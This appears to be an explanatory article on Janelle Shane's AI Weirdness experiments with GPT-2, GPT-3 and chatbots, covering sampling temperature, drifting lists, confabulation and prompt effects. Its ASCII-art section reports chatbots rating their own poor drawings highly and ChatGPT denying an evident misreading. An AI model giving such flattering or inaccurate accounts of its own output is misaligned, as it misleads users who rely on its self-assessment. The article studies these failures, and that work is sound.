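# Janelle Shane's AI Weirdness experiments with GPT-2, GPT-3 and later language models

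## From char-rnn to GPT-2, 2019

Janelle Shane is an optics researcher who writes AI Weirdness, a blog about the strange things that machine-learning programs produce. She began posting about them in 2016, using small neural networks that ran on a laptop. In 2019 she moved to GPT-2, a large language model from OpenAI, then in 2020 to its successor GPT-3, and later to chat models. The early programs could barely spell, while the later ones wrote clean, confident sentences, many of them false.

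Shane has a doctorate in electrical engineering and works on lasers by day. "My goal is humor," she said in *When Artificial Intelligence is Funny*, a 2017 profile by her old university, UC San Diego. According to Scientific American, she took up the hobby after seeing a list of machine-written recipes that called for shredded bourbon and chopped water. Her own first project was recipes, followed by paint colors ("Burf Pink"), guinea pig names ("Popchop"), pickup lines and fortune cookies. For nearly every project, she found a long list of human-written examples, often with help from readers, had a neural network imitate it, and published the results that made her laugh.

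### How the programs write

A neural network is a program that adjusts a large set of internal numbers, its parameters, to fit examples. The networks Shane uses for text are language models, which predict the next piece of a text. The model computes a probability for every possible next piece, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. During training, the program works through real writing and adjusts its parameters to make each piece that actually came next a little more probable, without checking whether a sentence is true or a recipe is edible.

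Before 2019, Shane usually used char-rnn, which processes text one character at a time. Andrej Karpathy (2015) released the code in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks* and invited readers to train it on any large chunk of text. Char-rnn trains each network from scratch, so a network trained on cat names has learned from no other English text.

GPT-2 came already trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The text came from 8 million web pages linked in Reddit posts that earned at least three points from other users, a rough sign that somebody had found the page worth reading. Radford, Wu and colleagues named the collection WebText in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019).

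A user can steer such a model by prompting or finetuning it. Prompting means giving the model an opening to continue, without changing its parameters. Finetuning means training the model a little further on a smaller set of examples, such as a list of costumes, so that its predictions shift toward those examples while it keeps much of what it learned earlier.

Either kind of model also has a setting called temperature, which Shane often calls creativity. It decides how often the program picks something other than the likeliest piece. If the model gives piece i the probability pᵢ, then at temperature T the program samples with the probability

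qᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose three letters could come next, with probabilities 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. At T = 0.5 the power is 2, so the probabilities are squared to 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01, then rescaled to about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. At T = 1 they stay the same, and at T = 1.4 they become about 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15.

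The shift is modest for a single letter but compounds over a whole name. If every letter of a twenty-letter name had these odds, the program would pick the likeliest letter all twenty times in about one name in seven at T = 0.5, and in about one in 25,000 at T = 1.4. According to the Stanford NLP Group's *Maximum Likelihood Decoding with RNNs*, a value such as 0.5 is usually chosen to guard against errors while keeping some of the variety that a program loses if it always takes the top choice.

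### Birds at rising temperatures

In 2017 Shane used char-rnn to generate bird names at a series of temperatures and posted the results on AI Weirdness. Birders had sent her a checklist of about 32,000 birds, about 14,000 of which had English common names, and the network went through the list about seven times. At a low temperature it produced names such as "Tree Sunangel" and "Lazuli Cuckooshrike". Shane looked up the second name and found that none of the 57 real cuckooshrikes was lazuli.

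At 1.0, the highest setting Shane normally uses, the bird network produced "Banded Spectacled Snake-Eagle" and, less plausibly, "Dead Flycatcher". At 1.4, a network trained on pies produced "Caramel Apple Wime Figl's Topped Sugrum's Pumpar", but the bird network still produced "Forest Tern". Shane did not call the bird names obviously strange until 1.6. That batch included "Buttmanxwecir", "Hoaly Titco's Badwinch" and "Red-bellied Pale-tufted Junkletar", but also "Moustached White Owl", which would probably fool most people who are not birders.

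These errors happen at the level of letters. The network had learned the pattern of bird names, with their hyphens and colored body parts, but once an unlikely letter broke a familiar sequence, it had no stock of English words to return to. The bird names also stayed plausible at higher temperatures than the pies did, partly because real bird names are so odd that invented ones seem less weird by comparison.

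### GPT-2's smallest version

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019, but at first released only the smallest version, which it listed at 117 million parameters. It later corrected this count to 124 million. The largest version had 1,542 million. Shane tried the small model the same week. Her AI Weirdness post "GPT-2: It learned on the Internet" opens with an unfinished sentence about the black-capped chickadee's native range, which she had the model complete. The continuation placed this North American songbird in Africa, described it as "powerfully seductive" and had it fighting "high-powered snakes".

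GPT-2 produced similar results from other prompts. Shane supplied a correct sentence about the inner and outer planets, and GPT-2 added that the solar system has "only one sun, Pluto". It continued a prompt about the outer orbitals of a carbon atom with text about miniature glaciers and then watermelons, which were recommended for stability. A recipe for quitterbread bars included coleslaw, a medicated towel and 20 baking sheets among its ingredients. The instructions began with boiling the butter, and the recipe ended as a sales listing for a painting, priced at $150. Shane thought the recipes were not much more coherent than those from her own networks, and suspected that GPT-2 had mixed in other kinds of "recipe" from its training data.

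GPT-2's memory impressed Shane. When asked for ten favorite animals, it numbered its entries from 1 to 5, went back to 3, and stopped at a second 5, with zebras in both the first and last lines. The list was poor, but by Shane's account GPT-2 stayed on one task better than any model she had worked with before.

GPT-2's sentences were coherent even when their facts were wrong. Shane credited the coherence to the way GPT-2 takes longer stretches of text into account, whereas her own networks lost track within a phrase or two. The amount of training text must have helped as well. All 8 million pages contained examples of grammar, but very few mentioned where chickadees live. A place name nearly always follows the words "native to", so a model can learn to put a common one there, such as Africa, long before it learns which place is correct. Until then, it can barely distinguish the right answer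 from a wrong one.

OpenAI's observations fit this reading. The company got reasonable samples about half the time on subjects covered heavily in the training pages, such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*, but the model could do badly on technical or obscure ones. OpenAI's list of known failures includes fires that burn under water. Shane also noticed that the phrasing of a prompt mattered more than its subject. When a prompt began "Behold, the three-toed sloth", the model listed bony paws and mandibles in a mock-grand style. It continued a warning never to microwave food as a stern safety notice about mercury and chili powder.

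Shane picks her examples because they are funny, so they show what kind of errors the model made but not how often it made them. OpenAI also picked its samples by hand, presumably by different criteria. In October 2019, Shane tried the next larger model as a source of practical knowledge in the AI Weirdness post *Easy Halloween treats generated by AI*, and it made the same kind of errors. Its sentences were smoother, but its instructions were no more useful to a cook. For example, a recipe for a blue, black and yellow cake called for green slime on the bottom.

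### Lists that wander

Lists suited GPT-2 well, since the web is full of them and the opening of a list makes the next item easy to predict. They also make errors easy to spot. In May 2019 Shane collected several in the AI Weirdness post *GPT-2: It can't resist a list*. One is a list of the medals that come after the traditional three. It starts plausibly with gold, silver, bronze and iron, then moves to "One Life", "One Titan" and "One Death". The tenth place is "Desert Citron", places 13 to 16 are all forms of "Inorganic Light" plating or spray, and the eighteenth is a "Gold Ornament".

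Much of this happens because the model predicts each new line from the text so far, including the lines it has already written, so a stray item soon becomes a pattern to continue. After "One Life", another line beginning with "One" is likely, and after two lines about plating, a third is likely too. The original subject remains at the top of the text, but the growing number of newer lines weakens its influence.

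GPT-2's list of wedding anniversary gifts drifts in the same way. It starts with the customary paper, cotton and leather for the first three years, but later gives "Crystal & Mental Training" for the eleventh, "Patterns & Data" for the thirteenth and "Digital storage on printer" for the twenty-seventh. The list also skips years 8, 26 and 28 and includes a "21TH" and a "22TH". Shane commented that GPT-2 is "not great at counting when the numbers get high".

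Longer lists gave GPT-2 more chances to stray from a category, but it could do so as early as the second item. In Shane's list of favorite animals, the model put maize second, after giraffes, and "Tiger Teeth" seventh. After eleven entries it broke off and started a new list of "aquatic or fleshy aquatic species", which included rubber wasps.

### Cats and costumes, before and after

Shane had given her older networks the same tasks, so the results can be roughly compared. In 2017 the AFK Cat Rescue in Huntsville, Alabama, needed names for a batch of kittens, and Shane trained char-rnn on several hundred names from the rescue and several thousand from cats registered in Toronto. According to her account on AI Weirdness (2017), early output included "Rglslwelph". A run of unexpectedly grand names followed because she had loaded a list of fantasy characters by mistake, and the rescue used one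 of them, "Parihen the Thawk", for a kitten. Even with the right list, the network produced "Hurter", "Hurler" and "Hurty" for an evening. Later names included "Jexley Pickle", "Snox Boops" and "Mumcake", as well as "Retchion" and "Trickles".

She went back to cats in June 2019 with GPT-2. Language Log's *Cat names from GPT-2* (2019) quotes her explanation that the old network had been trained on over 8,000 cat names and no other English, so it had not learned which letter combinations to avoid. GPT-2 mostly avoided them, except when it switched context without warning. This time she finetuned the model, using a free online notebook by the programmer Max Woolf. Neatorama's *Cat Names Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reprints some of the results under Shane's own headings, from fancy names to sinister and very weird ones. Like "Gangrene" and "Serendipitous Kill," the jokes "Whiskeridoo"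 and "Thelonious Monsieur" depend on existing words, and char-rnn could have produced those jokes only by luck.

The two lists differ mainly in why some names are unsuitable. Char-rnn assembled "Retchion" letter by letter, and its resemblance to "retch" was accidental, whereas GPT-2's "Gangrene" is a real word with the wrong associations for a kitten. The Morris Animal Refuge in Philadelphia still used the GPT-2 list for its foster kittens. Victor Tangermann reported in *This Neural Network Gives Kittens A+ Names Like "Mr Sinister"* that Mr. Sinister had already found a home.

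The Halloween costumes make a cleaner comparison because the list of examples stayed the same between 2018 and 2019. Shane had asked readers for costume ideas in 2017 and received over 4,500 (AI Weirdness, 2017). By 2018 the list had grown to more than 7,100, and she worked with *The New York Times* to train a different network on it (AI Weirdness, *It's neural net Halloween costume time*, 2018). She later counted 3,173 costumes without exact duplicates (AI Weirdness, 2025). In 2019 she finetuned GPT-2 on the same 7,100, so any improvement that year had to come from the model and its pretraining.

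The networks trained from scratch had generated costumes such as "Statue of Pizza". Shane later pointed out on AI Weirdness (2020) that they had no way to learn why the Statue of Liberty is a plausible costume and a statue of pizza isn't. GPT-2 generated "incognito llama", "gothy giraffe" and "space squirrel". Its output also included a jackalope and Carl Sagan, which Shane thought her earlier generators could not have produced. She attributed this to GPT-2's online training text, where these words appeared in contexts similar to those of the costumes on her list.

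GPT-2 still suggested costumes that would not work well for trick-or-treating. "Vampire in hot tub" would be hard to carry from door to door, and "telephone that accepts up to four numbers" would be hard to recognize without an explanation. High temperatures had a different effect than they had with char-rnn. When Shane raised the setting to 1.4 for her October 2019 drawing prompts, in AI Weirdness' *A.I.nktober*, the words stayed whole but the line breaks disappeared.

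GPT-2's original training data also showed up in its finetuned output. In *AIs named by AIs* (AI Weirdness, 2019), Shane wrote that a finetuned GPT-2 would occasionally produce Harry Potter fan fiction or conspiracy theories because it had seen so much of both. She had also noticed that some of its names for cats ("Kill All Humans") and guitar effects pedals ("Dangerous But Not Unbearably So") sounded like those of the self-aware spaceships in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which choose their own names. To see what GPT-2 would do with the actual ship names, she finetuned the 345-million-parameter version on 236 of them. She had to stop after six training steps, a matter of seconds, because the model was already memorizing the list, which she observed was a perfect solution to the task she had set.

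The interrupted model gave her "Friendly Head Crusher" and "Mini Cactus Cake Fight". It also gave her one name that was a long string of letters ending in a row of v's, so the old kind of failure had not entirely disappeared. The experiment cannot show whether the resemblance to Banks came from his books, from fans quoting them or from dry humor online in general.

### The staged release

OpenAI held back the larger versions because it feared that people would use them to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam and phishing. Shane reported this with some sympathy in her first GPT-2 post, agreeing that a forum full of angry, mostly coherent bots would be difficult to moderate. She doubted that holding the models back would achieve much by itself, because somebody else with time and money, such as a government, could train a similar one now that OpenAI had shown what the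 technique could do. She also thought the smaller version she was using would not fool many people.

Events supported her first point fairly quickly. By August, OpenAI (2019) had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. The company had already replaced its refusal with a "staged release" in May, according to MIT Technology Review (2019), putting out larger versions one at a time and studying the effects of each. The 355-million version (which Shane and OpenAI had been calling 345-million) appeared that month, the 774-million version in August and the full model in November.

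Research by OpenAI's partners at Cornell University suggested that the larger models could fool people. In one group of readers, 72% judged GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from *The New York Times*, although a person had chosen which GPT-2 articles to show them. When OpenAI (2019) released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Shane returned to the question three years later in the AI Weirdness post *The Baltimore Orioles Effect* (2022). She wrote that people were by then passing off machine text as human writing, but mostly to fill websites cheaply rather than to spread the divisive misinformation OpenAI had feared. Her example was cookingflavr, a site that published dozens of articles a day on all sorts of subjects. An article about whether to feed orioles all summer confused the songbird, which likes grape jelly, with the Baltimore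 baseball team, and included the claim that fans could expect to see a lot of grape jelly on the field. Shane named the effect after this example. It occurs when a model trained on internet text blends two very different things because their names are similar.

Shane could not say which model had written the site. A browser plugin put the chance of a human author at 0.02%, but it bases that estimate on how well GPT-2 can predict the text. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, and OpenAI did not consider even that accurate enough to rely on alone. The articles are more persuasive evidence that a program wrote them. The instructions for hanging a picture above a mantel start with preheating the oven to 350 degrees and include baking the picture for 10 to 12 minutes. An article on the Hardanger fiddle strays to the lur, a Norwegian wind instrument, and identifies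 it as a flatworm. Shane thought the program strayed because it was using only the last few things it had written. GPT-2's list of medals had strayed in a similar way into metal plating and sprays.

The site also gave wrong answers about health and about how to detect a gas leak. Shane thought these answers were at best a nuisance for anyone looking for real information. She worried more that another automated feature, such as the answers Google takes from web pages and shows above its search results, would start to highlight them.

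## Asking GPT-3 for facts, 2020 and 2021

Two years before she wrote about cookingflavr, Shane tested whether a language model could answer questions at all. In June 2020 OpenAI gave her a preview of its API, an online service for using GPT-3. The model has 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the largest GPT-2. The service did not yet offer finetuning, so she could steer the model only through the prompt.

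### Horses, giraffes and lasers

For the AI Weirdness post *All your questions answered* (2020), Shane typed a question after the letter Q and followed it with an A for GPT-3 to complete. She asked ten times how many legs a horse has. One answer was wrong ("Five. Count them yourself, but you better not touch 'em."), two were plainly correct, and seven were correct but odd, such as "Four. You don't count the horse's nose as a leg."

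GPT-3 did much worse when asked how many eyes a horse has, giving one right answer in ten. Its wrong answers included nine eyes and four eyes, "One in the front and three in the rear." Shane wondered whether a high temperature was causing the strange answers, so she lowered it until GPT-3 gave the same answer every time. That answer was "Four. Two in front, two in back."

Lowering the temperature makes the most likely answer even more likely, but does not change which answer that is. Suppose the correct answer is "two", and GPT-3 gives "four" a probability of 0.5, "two" 0.3 and "nine" 0.2. At a temperature of 1, it answers correctly 30% of the time. At 0.1, the probability of "four" rises to about 0.994 and that of "two" falls to about 0.006. If "two" had been the most likely answer, the same change would have made GPT-3 almost always right. A user who saw only the repeated answer could not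 tell these cases apart.

Lowering the temperature to 0.6 did make GPT-3's explanations of lasers, a subject Shane knows professionally, correct more often, though still not reliable. At first GPT-3 described a laser as a light beam that turns a gas into plasma and makes a cloud of smoke explode. It also defined the beam's frequency as the number of times the light switches on and off per second. Shane found the grammar, confidence and vocabulary convincing but the content "almost completely wrong". Fluent, confident text that states falsehoods as fact is called confabulation.

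Shane also asked GPT-3 how many giraffes are in the average living room, and the answers ranged from 1.5 to 43. One was "Two, but they won't talk to each other!" She pointed out that a sentence saying there are nine giraffes in a living room is nearly identical to one saying there are none. People rarely mention the absence of giraffes, so the false sentence may resemble GPT-3's training text more than the true one does.

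Shane considered whether the test was unfair, since few web pages explain how many eyes a horse has. For comparison, she asked GPT-3 when to use "through" and when to use "threw", a question that people do ask online and that has a standard answer. GPT-3 got it right only sometimes. In one reply it explained "throw" instead, with examples about a burglar and a duchess. She concluded that for GPT-3 "there's no real difference between sounding correct and actually being correct".

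### Facts about whales

Some of the answers looked like jokes. After answering about the horse, GPT-3 sometimes added another question, such as why the sky is blue ("Because blue is the only color the sun trusts"). Riddles on the web often have the same question-and-answer layout, so a wrong answer could mean that GPT-3 lacked the fact or that it was continuing a page of jokes. In the AI Weirdness post *Facts about whales* (2020), Shane tried to distinguish between these explanations by keeping the same subject and changing the prompt.

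Shane first gave GPT-3 joke facts from the Twitter account @awhalefact. GPT-3 successfully continued the prompt with more jokes in the account's informal style, including "whales and leviathans are secret friends".

Next she gave GPT-3 a list of eight true facts to extend. She set the temperature to 0.9 and had the program keep the most probable of ten attempts. Of the nine facts in the list she published, Shane marked four as true:

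- Whales are very intelligent.
- The oldest known whale is 211 years old.
- Whales eat 3,000 pounds of food a day (true only of some).
- The two main types are toothed and baleen whales.

The false ones included the claims that all whales have two blowholes and that one of the smallest whales is 3 feet long as an adult. Shane noted that the length was one character off, because the smallest whale grows to 9 feet. Keeping the best of ten attempts has the same limitation as lowering the temperature, because it selects the most probable text, and a model may assign "3 feet" as high a probability as "9 feet".

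When Shane gave GPT-3 a headline promising ten amazing facts about whales, it described dolphins that live in the desert and a sea too salty for whales. She then gave it the opening sentences of Wikipedia's article on whales, and it continued with paragraphs on humpbacks and orcas that she judged "basically 100% correct". But when she searched for individual sentences, she found that most were copied almost word for word from Wikipedia. One sentence about orcas had apparently been in the encyclopedia around 2008 and still appeared in 122 places online, including *Twilight* fan fiction.

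To get original facts, Shane wrote her own accurate paragraph about how whales evolved from small hoofed land mammals. The continuation was as polished as the Wikipedia one. It included the correct Latin species names for the blue, fin and sei whales, but also false statements that most types of whale are no larger than an adult human and that the extinct *Basilosaurus* was longer than a blue whale, along with a made-up group called "shovelnose" whales. In a last experiment, a scene with Darth Vader lecturing a stormtrooper, the plot took priority over the facts, and Vader announced that no human had ever seen a blue whale and lived.

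These results support Shane's conclusion only in part. GPT-3's training did not reward a true sentence over an equally probable false one, and its text about the shovelnose whale reads as smoothly as its text about the humpback. But GPT-3 was most accurate where many web pages repeat the same true sentences, and less accurate when it had to compose a statement it could not copy. The better laser explanations at 0.6 also suggest that probable text was true more often than improbable text. Statements that sounded correct were therefore often true, but GPT-3's prose gave readers no sign of which ones were false.

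### The bad-prompt objection

Other early users thought that tests like the one with the horse revealed more about the tester than about GPT-3. Gwern Branwen's *GPT-3 Creative Fiction*, a long page of experiments begun in June 2020, advises users to rethink the prompt if GPT-3 answers the question about a horse's eyes with a knock-knock joke. Branwen argues that a bad answer may come from unclear wording, too few examples or unsuitable settings, whereas a good one proves that the model has some piece of knowledge. For questions with one right answer, Branwen recommends either a low temperature or a high one with the most probable of twenty attempts selected.

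Arram Sabeti (2020) made the same point in *GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality*, and added a small experiment. Sabeti had GPT-3 begin a story five times under each of four introductions, keeping the title, "They Come From The Earth", and the invented author the same. When the introduction described an award-winning short story, the prose was more literary, with pilgrims at an altar and ancient buses hissing up the coast. When it described a story from fanfiction.net, the writing was plainer and had more spelling and grammar errors. Sabeti had predicted this order and did not select the best results, but Sabeti also judged the quality.

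The prompt also affected how GPT-3 answered questions. In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (2020), Kevin Lacker used OpenAI's suggested prompt, which contains several finished questions and answers. With those examples, GPT-3 correctly answered that a giraffe has two eyes and a frog has four legs. Lacker's better-known nonsense questions test how GPT-3 handles a false premise. The correct answers to his ordinary questions make it likely that Shane's bare Q and A format contributed to the four-eyed horse answer, even at the lowest temperature.

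Much of the objection does not apply to the whale test. Shane had noticed the problem with jokes herself, and her list of eight true facts left little doubt about what kind of text she wanted. She also used the most probable of ten attempts, which is close to what Branwen advised. More than half of the new facts were still false. But the test cannot show that GPT-3 lacked the right facts, and the Wikipedia prompt showed that it had absorbed plenty of them.

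Branwen wanted to know whether any prompt could get the answer out of GPT-3, while Shane wanted to know whether a person could rely on the answer they got. The existence of a better prompt doesn't much help someone who looks up whales because they know little about them, since they would already have to know the answer to see which prompt had worked.

### Larger models, longer lists and newer subjects

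OpenAI offered GPT-3 in four sizes, named Ada, Babbage, Curie and DaVinci from smallest to largest. Shane compared Ada and DaVinci in the AI Weirdness post *Botsplaining*, after a reader asked whether GPT-3 could condescendingly explain its own jokes. Her prompt was three smug but technically true explanations, including one that humans have coexisted with dinosaurs, because birds are dinosaurs.

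DaVinci, the larger model, was better at explaining than Ada, but its explanations were hardly more true. It matched the tone and usually stayed with one idea long enough to give a reason for it. In its explanations, flowers bend light toward pink to attract pollinators, including "birds and poets", and the Loch Ness Monster is technically a giant Cuban cigar. Ada could hardly stay on one subject for a sentence. One of its explanations went from dinosaur eggs on the moon to an FM station in Tallahassee, Florida.

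*Botsplaining* is weaker evidence about facts than the whale test. Shane had chosen truths that sound absurd, and a model that continues the pattern tends to produce more absurd-sounding statements, few of which can be true. Branwen's objection is stronger here. Shane's own explanation was that GPT-3 had learned to imitate most of the internet at once, including millions of fictional stories and plenty of conspiracy theories.

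She also tried a subject that GPT-3 could not have copied, because it appeared after the model's training data ended in late 2019. The AI Weirdness post *AI doesn't understand scale* used a meme that gave startup advice about tomatoes. In the meme, an investor buys ten plants for $50, replants every tomato, and after several rounds has 3.9 million tomatoes to sell for $1 each. Shane supplied the advice under the label "tomatoes" and let the models write the next entry.

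DaVinci learned the format from this single example and applied it to eggs, forks and chocolate milk. Its plan for wigs was to buy one for $50, wear it for six months until it broke, throw it away and repeat until there were 182 wigs to sell for $50 each. This would take 91 years, all the wigs would have been thrown away, and selling them at the purchase price would make no profit. Shane commented that DaVinci is not good at keeping track of physical objects because its world is text. Ada followed the format only partly and kept writing about tomatoes. One of its entries moved from cereal to canned potatoes and then to soap, and ran to more than twenty lines before Shane stopped it.

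GPT-3's greater size had improved its sentences and sense of format, but its long lists still drifted off topic. GPT-2's output had drifted from medals to metal plating, and in *GPT-3: It can't resist a list* on AI Weirdness, Shane reported that DaVinci, the largest GPT-3 model, was "no exception". Its instructions for an intimidating sponge cake end with hiding everything under a carpet.

GPT-3 also confused two animals that share a name. Megalodon is best known as a giant prehistoric shark, but it is also the name of a clam. In the AI Weirdness post *How to get AI to confuse a shark with a clam*, GPT-3 described a bivalve 2.5 meters long with a spiny shell and a powerful jaw for crushing prey.

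### Chatbots read their own lettering

By 2023 companies were selling language models as chatbots. They had trained these models further, partly on human ratings, to answer as helpful assistants. The joke answers had mostly gone, but Shane found that the chatbots still sounded confident. For AI Weirdness' *What does this say* (2023), she asked chatbots to draw words in ASCII art, pictures made of keyboard characters, and then to rate the result. Any reader could check the drawings at a glance, which wasn't true of a fact about lasers.

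OpenAI's ChatGPT drew the word "lies" as the clear letters "SIP". It rated the drawing as fairly accurate and, when Shane asked, denied that it read "SIP". She then pasted the same drawing into a new chat, where ChatGPT read it as "HELLO". Google's Bard read it as "Google". If ChatGPT had been misreading the shapes consistently, it should have read "lies" again in the new chat. Shane concluded that ChatGPT's answers in the first chat had stayed consistent with the conversation, and that without that context it gave a common answer.

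Bard's own lettering came out as mangled cows, possibly because its training data included similar ones drawn by the Linux program Cowsay. Bard gave its cow for the word "accuracy" 8 out of 10 and praised the curves of the Y and U. In an earlier post, *ASCII art by chatbot*, it had given full marks to a running unicorn that looked more like a heap. Shane later found in *Chatbot SVG* that chatbots also overrate pictures they draw with code.

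ASCII art is an unusually hard test for a model that receives a picture as a string of characters, and not every result was so poor. Bayani (2024), in *Testing the Depth of ChatGPT's Comprehension via Cross-Modal Tasks Based on ASCII-Art*, found the abilities of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, "not totally lacking". Shane's stronger evidence is that the chatbots gave a reading every time, even when there was nothing to read. Microsoft's Bing chat stripped the layout from a drawing and said the remaining jumble of slashes and underscores spelled "BING". In Shane's earlier post *Search or fabrication?*, Bing chat had insisted that Shane's own blog contained a post about *Battlestar Galactica*. Shane found it astonishing that companies were marketing such models as search engines.

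### Why models confabulate

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a more exact account of what Shane had observed. A model can learn spelling from regularities in millions of words, but birthdays follow no pattern that would let it predict one from a person's name. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model with no training beyond that text should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

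Further training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage it. They give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. A guess with probability p of being right then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

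This is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points, so a model with 60% confidence in its answer scores better on average by answering "I don't know".

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found signals inside the chat model Claude 3.5 Haiku that make it decline questions by default, and others that respond to familiar names and switch the refusal off. The model can make up an answer when a name is familiar but it has too little information about it. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, who published char-rnn, Claude named a famous one that he had not written. GPT-3 in 2020 had not been trained to decline questions, which helps explain why it always gave some number of giraffes.

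Shane's results from 2020 are now out of date, and some of GPT-3's answers had already changed by 2022. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) described how Gary Smith, a critic of AI, first received contradictory answers when he repeated questions, including one about walking downstairs, and later got the same sensible answer each time. This change is difficult to interpret because OpenAI may have improved the model generally or corrected those particular answers.

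The improvement has since become general. Leading models now answer easy questions more accurately than in these experiments, where one answer in ten about a horse's eyes was right and four of nine facts about whales were true. They also no longer need eight examples to keep from answering a serious question with a joke.

Shane's practice of asking the same question ten times is still useful, because asking once can easily miss infrequent errors. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors falling at random, gets all ten tries right only about 74% of the time.

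## GPT-3 plays along with the premise, 2020 to 2022

GPT-3 played along with whatever text it received, continuing it as if its premise were true, however absurd. This made it unreliable with facts but good at fiction. In her first post about the API, *This is the OpenAI API. It makes spookily good twitter bots* (2020), Shane typed the opening of a chat and wrote the bot's first line herself: "Foolish mortal! I am the god of the internet." GPT-3 continued in the same voice, with lines that demanded worship and threatened her computer with a bot attack. When she told it to go ahead, the attack came from "(insert name of random bot here)", an unfilled placeholder.

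Shane also gave GPT-3 a few examples of a style and had it rewrite a polite office message about dirty dishes to match. The new version included a threat to unleash "my dogs of war" and the line "the sanctity of the office sink has been violated."

Her longest test in that post used @dog_rates, a Twitter account that introduces users' dogs and scores every one at least 10 out of 10. She showed 15 recent tweets to GPT-3, each preceded by a name and a topic. It then wrote new ones in the same voice, and she could request one by typing a name and topic, such as Godzilla and "stomp". She estimated that about 19 in 20 were reasonable, while the rest were far off target or even mentioned drugs. GPT-3 did worse at imitating Shane's own tweets, which follow a less consistent format. Perhaps a third of the imitations were entertaining, and one in 20 was something she might plausibly have written.

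In 2019 Shane had finetuned GPT-2 for this kind of imitation, but GPT-3 needed only the 15 tweets in its prompt, with no retraining. If x is the prompt and y₁, y₂ and so on are the pieces of the continuation, the probability of the whole continuation is

P(y | x) = Πₜ P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Every factor depends on the prompt, so a different opening changes the odds of every later piece. Each factor also depends on the lines the model has already written, so one threat from the god of the internet made another more likely, as happened with GPT-2's stray medals.

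### Three lists of cakes

Shane then tried the method on her own blog. For the post *AI AI Weirdness* (2020), she gave GPT-3 a greeting to readers and most of a sentence about training a neural net to generate something, leaving the model to fill in the subject. The model's answers were numbers between -1 and 1, a page that repeats one word, and the British rail timetable. Other attempts ended before the technical introduction was over, or described pictures that readers would never see.

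So she picked the subject herself, cakes, and wrote three different opening paragraphs. The creativity setting stayed the same.

| What the opening told the reader | Some of the titles GPT-3 added |
|---|---|
| A neural net did terribly at inventing cakes, and half its titles seem to contain non-food ingredients | "Dr. Huge Crust", "Huge Aluminum Easy Nuts Beans Pancakes", "Sticky Meat Orange Stew", "Honey Honey Lemon Lemon Honey Lemon" |
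| A neural net did well, and most of its titles could appear on real recipe blogs | "Sunset Strawberry Cake", "Butter Lemon Cake", "Seaweed Chocolate Cake", "Mozilla Grape Cake" |
| A cooking blogger is listing the most common cakes in the Midwest | "Angel Food Cake", "German Chocolate Cake", "One-Bowl Chocolate Cake", "Ranch Shortbread" |

Char-rnn wrote strange names because it could do no better. GPT-3 wrote better names in the third list, but produced "Honey Honey Lemon Lemon Honey Lemon" when the prompt described a failing program. Its training text included blog posts about simpler networks, so it had examples of such failures. Shane concluded that, for GPT-3, neural net weirdness had become "a writing style it knows how to produce on command".

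A simplified calculation shows how an opening can do this. Suppose every cake list is either a joke list or an ordinary one, and a title involving spaghetti makes up one entry in 50 on joke lists and one in 10,000 on ordinary ones. If the opening makes a joke list 90% probable, the probability of such a title is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.0001, or about 0.018. If the opening makes a joke list only 1% probable, the figure drops to about 0.0003, 60 times lower. GPT-3 doesn't divide lists into two kinds like this, but its predictions shift in a similar way.

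The imitation was loose. Every word in the "terrible" list is a real word, whereas char-rnn at a high temperature had produced pies with "Wime Figl's". Only two of the 13 titles contain an obvious non-food (ink and aluminum), although, according to the opening, about half would. The "good" list also has two: tobacco and Mozilla (the organization behind the Firefox browser). Both lists include a cake with spaghetti and caramel, and they differ mostly in whether the words make sense together.

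Shane published only one list per opening, whereas Sabeti had run each story introduction five times. A second run might have been tamer or wilder. Her openings also differed in several ways at once. She asked for the strangest titles in the first and the most interesting in the second, and in the third she replaced the AI blogger with a cook. It is therefore impossible to tell from the lists which words made the difference, or how big the difference usually is. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between aluminum pancakes and angel food cake, but it could account for some of the smaller gap between the second and third lists. A better test would be to generate dozens of lists for each opening, changing one phrase at a time, and have people rate the titles without knowing which opening produced them.

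Shane got a similar result with Halloween costumes that year. When she gave GPT-3 the opening of an article about popular costumes, it wrote what she called on AI Weirdness "a fairly boring imitation of dozens of articles". She suggested that the creative work might now lie in nudging a model away from the ordinary. Her follow-up post, *AI supervillains*, reused the trick from the cake lists, in which GPT-3 "can play along with an opening" she has written. She also used invented settings for her October drawing prompts, with a space-station story in the 2020 list and an interview in *Botober 2022*.

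### A clam with a shark's teeth

The cake openings were false, since Shane had trained no such network, but her megalodon prompt was zoologically accurate. In the AI Weirdness post *How to get AI to confuse a shark with a clam*, she asked for a Montana State University press release about new mollusk fossils of the genus *Megalodon*, with details of "the bivalve's anatomy and behavior". She could phrase this as a request because OpenAI had finetuned this version of GPT-3 to follow instructions.

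GPT-3's press releases kept the premise that the animal was a bivalve but described it as a shark-like predator. In one press release it was 15 meters long and stunned its prey with its muscular foot. In another it had sharp teeth, a keen sense of smell and a top speed of 30 miles per hour. The real animal apparently looked much like a medium-sized modern clam and almost certainly fed by filtering water.

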